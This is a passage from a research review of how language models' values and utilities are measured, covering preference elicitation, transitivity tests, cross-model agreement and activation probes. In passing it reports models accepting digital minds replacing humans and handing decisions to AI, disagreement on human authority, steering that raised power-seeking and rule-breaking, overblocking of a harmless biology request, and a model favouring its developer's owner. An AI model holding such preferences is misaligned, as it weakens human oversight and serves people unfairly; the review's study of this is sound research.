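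Mikaelson and colleagues then compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families in 21 situations. Some situations varied who would receive the tokens and what the tokens would bring, and others were realistic stories about subjects such as medicine, farming or an AI's own autonomy. The older Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each chose differently in 5 to 13 of the situations than when choosing between bare numbers. Their successors each did so in at most one, which concerned a teachers' pension fund.

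The older models could do the sums. Most of them stated the expected value even when they chose against it, but they more often let the story override the number. Newer models tended to calculate and stop there. The share of GPT answers that never engaged with the story rose from 35% to 93%. (These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they actually decided.)

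Rules other than expected value can also produce this stability. When a story attached a definite consequence to the low outcome, such as the closure of a bridge, some models avoided that risk however the researchers phrased the question. Choices were least stable when the story left open whether to maximise a number or be careful. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that stability depends on whether a model can settle on one rule, whatever that rule is.

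The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic stories. It preferred a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review to a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. The other models were not risk-neutral everywhere either. GPT-5.6 Sol would accept a sure amount about 8% below a gamble's expected value when that value reached $10 million.

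A model that reduces every story to its expected value will look highly coherent, but its choices will reveal little about what else it values. Calculating expected value could also explain part of the lottery results of Mazeika and colleagues, whose standard lotteries state their probabilities and often involve sums of money. The trend is weaker for events without stated probabilities, which fits this explanation. But such calculation can't explain the ranking of the 500 outcomes, because a kayak and a fall in poverty have no common quantity to calculate.

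## Where a single utility function fails

A fitted utility function predicts about nine in ten of GPT-4o's choices between outcomes when the model must pick one of two fixed statements. Researchers have since offered models a neutral answer, changed the statements in small steps, and tested whether one ranking plus random noise could have produced the choices.

### A neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues also used forced choices to compare the value that models place on lives in 11 countries. For each country they fitted the curve

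U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. Two numbers of lives with the same utility give an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of countries. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

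Forced choice can therefore turn the lack of a clear preference into an apparent ranking, but this alone does not explain a ten-to-one exchange rate. If GPT-4o used nationality only to break ties, it would still save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person, and the fitted rate would be much closer to 1. Khan and colleagues did not test this, because they averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates. "No preference" is also the socially desirable answer, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright, even if its choices taken together favour one. A better test would keep the neutral option and vary the numbers, because a model that values all lives equally should stop answering "No preference" as soon as one option saves more people.

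Models also differ in how often they pick a neutral answer. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons of values, the models did so in 48% to 100% of cases. In concrete dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly picked a side, while small Mistral models were neutral almost every time. Such large differences probably reflect answering habits as well as real indifference, so a neutral option may distort the results even though it avoids forcing a choice.

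### Wording, order and other details

Khan and colleagues also asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, along six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues varied four details of the task: whether the models rated the two letters together or separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the models answered as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and whether they gave reasons first. Of the 24 combinations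 of a dimension and a change, 14 produced a statistically significant shift, compared with about one expected by chance.

The size of these shifts is harder to judge. For two of the four changes (separate ratings and giving reasons), the formula multiplies each group's average by that group's share of the data before subtracting. This halves the difference when the groups are the same size, and when they aren't, it can produce a difference even if the averages are the same. Some of the changes are also more than superficial, since an applicant and a hiring manager may look for different things in a letter, and reasoning first may give a model good grounds for a different rating.

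An earlier study was more favourable to the models. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that large models gave fairly similar answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On their measure of inconsistency, which runs from 0 to 0.46, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions and people averaged 0.29. Llama 3's score varied widely by topic and was about 0.4 on euthanasia but 0 on women's rights.

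The comparison with people favours the models, because Moore and colleagues used the probabilities behind a model's answers but only the final answers of people. A model that moves from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes" therefore counts as almost perfectly consistent, while a person who moves from "yes" to "no" counts as completely inconsistent.

Mazeika and colleagues answer the objection about wording by showing that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, spelling, phrasing and labels. But all of these checks kept the forced choice. They also measured correlations across the whole list of outcomes, which depend mostly on large gaps in utility, such as the one between receiving a kayak and an asteroid impact. The correlations can stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities change order, and lives in different countries plausibly have similar utilities.

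*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of risky options and showed them each pair in both orders. When one option was better on both risk and return, reversing the order never changed a model's choice (0 of 1,260 cases). It changed the choice in 14% of cases when a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% when the two options had equal estimated utility, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' reading of order effects as a sign of indifference. It also suggests that a fitted ranking is reliable for large differences in utility but less so for small ones.

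### Ladders of seven steps

*Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, examines small differences between outcomes. It starts from the requirement that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of these ladders, running from worst version to best, was in the right order, and 100 of 146 passed.

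Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements, answering 20 times per pair. Every combination of a ladder and a comparison statement thus gives a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes the test, called strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows three possible curves as numbers of wins out of 20, the first two adapted from an example by Ajayi and colleagues:

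| | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | passes |
| Small dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | fails |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 5 in 9 of 20 answers and step 4 in 10 of 20. The third passes even though the model's choices never respond to the improvements. Such unchanging choices may be reasonable, for example if the comparison statement is so good that no step could beat it.

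When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models can identify the better step but do not apply this consistently when comparing the steps with something else.

The gap between the two figures exaggerates the inconsistency, because the first counts single pairs and the second requires six steps in a row to be in order. If each step independently had a 91.7% chance of being in order, 59.5% of curves would pass. The audit also favoured ladders on which models would agree, since it removed any ladder that GPT-5.5 ordered differently.

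Chance alone can also make a curve fail. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing each step matched the rising curve above (10% for step 1, 20% for step 2 and so on). If its 20 answers per step were independent, the measured curve would dip at least once about 60% of the time, and the model would fail the test despite being perfectly coherent. The real noise is probably smaller, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. They describe a resampling check that would separate noise from real dips, but their main results do not include it.

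### Size, reasoning and flat curves

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in more capable models. The ladders show no such trend within the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle-sized model did best. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, which a flat curve cannot have.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
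|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Letting the three GPT models reason before answering raised all their pass rates, and the smallest, Nano, improved the most. Nano with reasoning passed more often than the full-size model without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make small models more coherent, though they did not test this.

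The two measures rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations and the lowest share of upward trends, because many of its curves are flat. Of the models in the table, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responds to the improvements most often and also fails most often. Reasoning also reduced the share of upward trends in every GPT model, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves. A fairer test would count only curves where the model's choices change, and ignore dips that chance could explain.

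Pass rates also differed by subject, with the lowest for personal freedom and religion and the highest for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the difference to disagreement in the training text. This would fit Moore and colleagues' finding about controversial topics, but there were only three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species.

### What the predictive score shows

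Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the steps help to predict choices. For each ladder they fitted

log-odds of choosing step t over statement c = α + β(t − 4) + γ(c),

where β is the gain from moving up one step and γ(c) adjusts for how hard statement c is to beat. They fitted this to 80% of the pairs and predicted the answers to the rest. The average score was 91.8%. This is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a random answer in favour of the ladder statement than to a random answer against it. With the steps shuffled, the score was 66.4%, which reflects the comparison statements alone.

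This result supports a single utility function more than it undermines one. The formula is a simple utility function in which every step adds the same amount, and it predicts most choices well. So the low pass rates mean that the function gets the broad order right but misses local detail. However, Ajayi and colleagues fitted each ladder separately, so the score cannot show whether all 100 ladders share one dimension.

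### Strong stochastic transitivity

A dip in a curve does not always contradict a ranking. If a model chooses step 4 over some statement 90% of the time and step 5 only 85% of the time, it still prefers both steps to the statement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that variable choices are not in themselves irrational, since a chooser with a fixed ranking may sometimes depart from it by mistake.

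The dip does break a stricter condition, called strong stochastic transitivity. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y. If P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half, the condition requires that

P(x, z) ≥ the larger of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

For example, a model that chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The idea is that x and z lie further apart than either neighbouring pair, so the choice between them should be at least as clear.

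*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this condition on seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The self-driving car task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four prompts.

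Chawla and colleagues estimated how many violations chance would produce. They scored each item by its average win rate against all the others, then fitted a curve that turns the gap between two scores into a choice probability, assuming only that a larger gap never lowers the probability. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve. The real answers broke the condition significantly more than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task, and the excess remained when they held the prompt and option order fixed. They conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices.

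### Unequal noise can break the condition

That conclusion is too strong, because the simulation assumes that every item is equally noisy. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own standard deviation, and such a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity with a single ordering. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then

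P(x, y) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(7.07) ≈ 1.00

P(y, z) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 10²)) = Φ(0.10) ≈ 0.54

P(x, z) = Φ(2/√(0.1² + 10²)) = Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.58

The condition requires P(x, z) to be about 1.00, but it is 0.58. The chooser has one ranking, x above y above z, but its judgement of z varies so much that any comparison with z is close to 50/50. A model's judgement might vary like this for an ambiguous outcome or a city it has little information about.

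A Thurstonian model cannot produce a true cycle, in which a language model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each more than half the time. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. However, fifty items form 19,600 sets of three, so a few cycles could arise by chance. Testing whether cycles are more common than a Thurstonian model predicts would bear directly on the utility functions of Mazeika and colleagues, but the published controls do not include such a test.

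### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings and uses one of them for each answer. Such a mixture can produce cycles even though each ordering is transitive. Suppose a model follows each of these orderings a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

The model then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Voting theorists have long known that this paradox occurs in elections, where majority preferences can be circular even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

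The statistical model is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Ordering k has a weight π(k), and the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i, j) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(θ(i, k) − θ(j, k)) ],

where θ(i, k) is the score of item i in ordering k, σ is the logistic function, and α(k) is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss. The fit allows up to five orderings. To summarise the weights, Chawla and colleagues use the effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as only 1.38.

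| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

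An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well. Counts near five are also uncertain because, in tests on simulated data, the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five.

The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts choices on new pairs. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly left out a fifth of the pairs and fitted the models to the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the missing choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. More parameters alone would not produce these gains. But the Bradley-Terry ordering also assumes equal noise, so a single ordering with unequal noise might do as well as the mixture.

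Models with more effective orderings also do not consistently show more violations, as they would if multiple orderings were the main cause. Gemma 4 31B has one effective ordering on the Moral Machine and still violates strong stochastic transitivity significantly more than the simulation. On half-lives, among the six models with published figures, OLMo 3 7B has the largest excess of violations (0.077) with 1.00 effective orderings, while GPT-OSS 20B has the smallest excess (0.019) with 1.99. Something other than multiple orderings must cause many of the violations, and unequal noise is a good candidate.

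The figure for people also differs in meaning because it pools answers from many participants, so the orderings may belong to different people. The ordering with the largest weight (59%) favors children and pregnant women, and the second (26%) favors doctors and executives. The figure for each language model pools repeated answers from the same model to four prompts, some of which assigned it a role, so some of its orderings may belong to particular prompts.

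### Why factual questions yield several orderings

Ranking cities by population has only one correct answer, but four of the seven models had clearly more than one effective ordering on that task, and four did on half-lives. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st of the 50 cities in its main ordering but 3rd in two others, which have a combined weight of 41%.

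A single ordering with a wide spread for Denver could produce similar answers, but the two explanations predict different results for mid-sized cities. If the model switches between placing Denver near the top and near the bottom, Denver should beat each of them in roughly 41% of comparisons. If its estimate of Denver varies smoothly, Denver should win more often against the smaller ones.

Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple orderings as several coherent systems of value when the subject is moral questions or jokes. The number of orderings alone cannot justify interpreting different subjects differently. If 4.48 orderings of half-lives reflect confusion, 4.89 orderings of people to sacrifice may too. The content of the orderings could show which interpretation is right, but there is little evidence so far. Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembles the main human one (rank correlation 0.68), but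 that model has only one ordering. Gemma 3 12B's two main orderings match neither of the main human ones, and one of the model's orderings spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a pushchair. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check that the orderings they infer are real.

### More degrees of freedom or less stable answers

A mixture of orderings takes more numbers to describe than a single ordering. One Bradley-Terry ordering of 50 items has 49 free scores, and five have 245, plus their weights. The model's values need not have five times as many degrees of freedom, because these depend on what could vary independently from one trained model to another. Suppose two models share the same two moral orderings, but one follows the first ordering 70% of the time and the other follows it 30% of the time. A single number then describes the difference between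 them, even though each model has two full rankings. If training could instead change every score in both orderings separately, the models could differ in 98 scores as well as the weight. Fitting a mixture to one model's answers doesn't show which case holds.

If the extra orderings come from confusion or uneven noise, they make the answers less stable but don't reflect additional values. The factual tasks show that this happens, and the violations in models with a single effective ordering suggest that it is common. One could test for this in moral choices by asking a model for many comparisons in the same conversation. If the model adopts one of several value systems at the start, its answers within each conversation should fit one ordering, but that ordering should vary between conversations. If its judgements are unstable, contradictions should also appear within single conversations.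 Chawla and colleagues asked for each comparison separately, so their data cannot distinguish these two explanations.

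## How much models agree with one another

A factor analysis across models misses any value on which they all agree. Agreement also does not determine how many dimensions the remaining differences have, because similar models can still differ slightly in many independent ways.

### Utilities that converge with capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities of 21 models over their list of outcomes. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the utilities, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and around 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose substantially with MMLU scores, including between models from different families. They call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping pre-training data causes it, since large models also come to represent facts in similar ways.

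Falling noise could produce the same pattern. If the errors in two models' utilities are independent,

observed similarity = true similarity × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r is a model's reliability, the share of the variance in its fitted utilities that isn't error. Suppose the true similarity between any two models is 0.8, whatever their size. Two large models with a reliability of 0.95 would then show a similarity of 0.76, and two small ones with a reliability of 0.3 would show 0.24. The utilities would seem to converge although nothing had changed except the noise.

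Small models are noisier, but this probably explains only part of why they agree less with one another. Each outcome appears in about 36 pairs with 20 answers each, so its utility is estimated from some 700 answers, and randomness from one answer to the next mostly averages out. Inconsistencies tied to a particular pair average out less well, because there are only 36 pairs. Even so, the weakest models' utilities predict roughly 65% of held-out choices. If inconsistencies are independent from pair to pair, that implies a reliability of about 0.8, which would lower a true similarity of 0.8 to 0.64. By this rough estimate, noise alone would not reduce similarity among the smallest models to near zero.

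That cause could be different values or just different habits, such as favouring the longer description. Mazeika and colleagues could measure the noise directly by fitting each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of the pairs, and correlating the two sets of utilities.

It is also uncertain how much pre-training data contributes to the agreement, because developers give their assistants similar post-training, and Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally set the values their small models expressed. Some of the agreement needs little explanation, since any model that understands the list will rank an asteroid impact below a kayak.

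### Left and right among simulated politicians

Mazeika and colleagues also elicited models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the utilities of more than 30 politicians and party averages, then ran a principal component analysis on the simulated utilities and the models' own together. The first component, which separates left from right, explained 74.0% of the variance, and the second explained 8.8%. Most of the models cluster on the left.

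The 74.0% may have little to do with how models differ from one another. In an invented example, 15 politicians score +6 on an axis, 15 score −6 and ten models all score −5. Differences among the politicians account for 85% of the variance on that axis, the gap between the average politician and the average model accounts for the other 15%, and differences among the models account for none. An analysis of the models alone might find a different first component, or none that stood out.

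The portrayals of politicians also all come from one model, Llama. If it makes them more consistently partisan than the real politicians are, the first component will be too large even as a description of US politics.

The tight cluster is better evidence because it shows the models have similar policy preferences. But training can change those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with profiles drawn from US census data and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the assembly's choices. The model moved away from the cluster, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

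### Twelve models and 300,000 trade-offs

Models agree much less when a request puts two good things in conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They were testing model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

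Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that makes it hard to serve both values, plus two versions in which the user already leans towards one side. In one request, the user asks whether an internet provider should charge poor rural communities less than rich cities. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

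Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and each model's answer was then scored by matching it to a point on the scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values, whichever is larger.

Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 showed a significant difference between at least two models, and over 70,000 showed wide divergence. The first figure could be this high even if any two models rarely differed. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if each pair differed in just 2% of scenarios, independently of the rest, 74% of scenarios would contain at least one difference. The second figure is stronger evidence of disagreement, but a single outlying model can put a scenario in the high-disagreement set. The threshold was a standard deviation of 1.5, which the scores would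 reach if six models scored 3 points above the other six, or if eleven scored 6 and one scored 0.

Models from the same company also disagree. After removing similar scenarios, Zhang and colleagues found 21,953 in which OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini differed by at least 3 points, and 9,245 in which Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. Some of these differences have nothing to do with values. For example, a separate safety filter on Opus 4 blocked many biology questions, including a harmless request for a study plan.

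Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4 name the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others, and sorted these into 26 categories. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility, OpenAI models for efficiency, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth. Models did not divide clearly by company on business effectiveness or social equity, although some expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others. If the models differed along a single dimension, every category would rank them in the same order or its reverse. The categories grouped the models differently, which suggests at least two dimensions, though asking for distinctive values exaggerates the contrasts.

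The results provide little evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult. They also acknowledge that the values and most of the judgments came from Claude models.

### Favourite people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind *Utility Engineering*, now publishes separate rankings for several newer models. In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) have models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 choose between two people, companies or countries at a time. Each model compares every pair once in each order and gives a brief reason before choosing. A Bradley-Terry statistical model converts the wins into Elo scores, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of being chosen.

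The Center for AI Safety compares people using four questions, including which person the model cares about more and which it trusts more to do the right thing. Two models could agree on one of these questions and disagree on the other. The method also drops refusals and offers no neutral option, so two models that rank countries differently may just be choosing differently between countries they value equally.

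The Decoder describes a less formal test, a demo by the nonprofit CivAI, in which models disagreed more clearly. CivAI asked 20 models to name their favourite person. Almost all chose Mahatma Gandhi, but the latest Grok models always chose Elon Musk, whose company developed them.

### Judging who owns what

Agreement among models is easier to interpret when people answer the same questions. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 stories about disputed property to 24 models and 108 people in China. In one story, A gives B a bundle of wild grass and B weaves it into a rabbit. Respondents divided 100 points between the claimants according to how strongly they thought the object belonged to each. Every model answered each story five times.

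| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between two respondents | 0.829 | 0.700 |
| Components needed for 80% of the variance | 14 | 18 |
| Evenness of the division within an answer (0 to 1) | 0.788 | 0.506 |
| Stories with one shared view | 28 | 18 |
| Stories with distinct camps | 5 | 14 |
| Stories with scattered answers | 9 | 10 |

A similarity of 0.829 means that turning one model's answer into another's requires moving an average of 17 of the 100 points, compared with 30 between two people's answers. Along the 18 main components of the human answers, the models' total variance was 32.6% of the human variance.

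Models agree more closely partly because they divide ownership more evenly than people do, which leaves less room to differ. Two people who each award an object entirely to a different claimant differ by 100 points, while two models that split it 60–40 and 40–60 differ by only 20, even though they also favour different claimants.

The models did not simply share the human majority's view either. When a smith forged a sword from someone else's iron, people formed two camps, giving the smith about 14 or 70 points, and the models settled on 70. When a wave carried off a piece of amber before its discoverer could pick it up, most people gave the later finder everything, while the models split into camps at 40 and 70 points. In none of the 14 stories that divided people into camps did the models form camps too. (The criteria were stricter for models, whose camps also had to include several different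 models.)

The models varied much less than people, but describing their differences took almost as many components. Fourteen components is also a large number for 24 models, because their average answers can vary along at most 23 dimensions, compared with 55 for the people.

Noise inflates the component count, however. Xiao and colleagues analysed all five answers from each model separately, and answers from different models were on average about 1.8 times as far apart as repeated answers from one model. Squaring that ratio suggests that roughly 30% of the variance came from differences between repeated answers, and this variance can spread over many components. The human count contains noise too, but it can't be estimated because each person answered only once per story. Analysing the components of each model's average answers would give a better count, preferably with more than five repetitions.

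In the study of 45 questionnaires, by contrast, five components explained 74% of the variance after each questionnaire was reduced to one score. The ownership study kept every story separate, so differences specific to one story could remain in the data.

### Preferences about the future

Models may also agree on larger questions. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models how to run a leading AI company, how to spend charitable money and which long-term futures to prefer. They mostly agreed on which causes deserve priority. They were fairly accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases without consent, and of people handing decisions to AI if welfare rose enough. They generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs and preferred a world with several powers to one under a single ruler.

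The models differed in how large the welfare gains had to be. They disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Gundlach calls the evaluation exploratory, and he has not yet tested how robust the answers are. It took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run. AI models also helped word the questions, so some of the agreement may depend on the phrasing.

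### Agreement and clear guidance

Models agree most where their training encourages similar responses. They rank disasters below gifts, and all twelve models in the stress test refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming. They differ more when a request forces a choice between two accepted values, such as fairness and profit, or when the developer has a stake in the answer, as with Grok and Musk.

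The stress test provides some evidence that unclear guidance contributes to disagreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. If five different answers all violate the specification, its principles may conflict. For example, models are supposed to assume good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information. The three models that judged compliance agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time, so the specification is also open to interpretation.

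## Whether expressed values appear in activations and behaviour

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes might appear only when it is asked to rank them. If the ranking has a wider influence, it should also be detectable in the model's activations and in its behaviour on tasks that don't involve questions about values.

### Linear probes for utility

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers:

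predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the activations after the model has read an outcome. Researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that the predictions match the utilities they fitted to the model's choices, then test the probe on data they held back. The weights define the direction in activation space along which the predicted utility rises fastest.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on the activations of three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest model's probe predicted choices hardly better than chance, while the largest model's did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Each probe uses the activations for one outcome at a time, so a large model's activations evidently contain much of the information needed to rank an outcome before any comparison. The published figures are for whichever layer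 scored best on the test data, which somewhat overstates the probes' accuracy. The choices themselves may also explain part of the trend, since a probe can't recover a ranking from a model that hardly has one.

A more serious problem is that a probe may detect what an outcome is about instead of how the model values it. A probe that only distinguished gifts, chores and disasters would predict many of the choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with two newer models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and the researchers fitted a utility to each task. The probes' predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen for new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 for topics left out of the training data. Both probes did better than one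 trained on a text-embedding model, which represents the content of a task but plays no part in the choice.

Two further experiments make it more likely that the probe measures preference. Under the model's default persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher, but the text-embedding probe still scored them lower. The researchers then steered Gemma by changing its activations while it ran. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

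Gemma therefore has an internal quantity that both tracks and influences which task it picks. But this quantity shifts with the character the model is playing, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences beneath all the characters. The quantity also doesn't show how many values Gemma has, because a single direction can represent a utility function that combines any number of considerations, just as a house's price is a single number that depends on its size, location and condition.

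### Directions for Schwartz's ten values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for a separate direction for each of Schwartz's ten values, mainly in small Qwen and Llama models. They took 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots and collected each model's answers, once without instructions and once with a prompt to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. The direction for that value is

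v = average activations in answers that express it − average activations in answers that do not.

This gives each value two directions, one with the prompt and one without, and the researchers computed the axis the two have most in common. They ran a principal component analysis on the ten shared axes from Qwen2.5-7B. The first two components explained 72.5% of the variance, and the values formed groups much like those on Schwartz's circle.

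Ten vectors can vary along at most nine dimensions once their average is subtracted. If they were unrelated and equally long, each component would explain a ninth of the variance, so two would explain 22%. (Random directions would give slightly more by chance.) If the vectors formed a perfect circle, two components would explain 100%. The observed 72.5% is much closer to 100% than the 22% for unrelated vectors is, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variance to the other seven components.

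Some of the structure may come from the labels. If GPT-4o-mini labelled mostly the same answers as expressing benevolence and universalism, the two directions would be similar because they came from nearly the same comparison. The analysis also treats the ten values as respondents, so it describes how one model arranges ten concepts, not how models differ. As with Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, the model may have learned only which values go together in people.

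The directions affect what the model writes. Adding the unprompted directions to Qwen's activations raised its scores for the chosen values on Schwartz's English questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points out of 6, and adding the prompted ones raised them by an average of 2.44. In a set of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and rule-breaking, while steering towards benevolence reduced both.

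### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of values. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get a role vector. Some roles had two vectors, because a model sometimes takes on a character completely and sometimes remains an AI with a few of the character's traits. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

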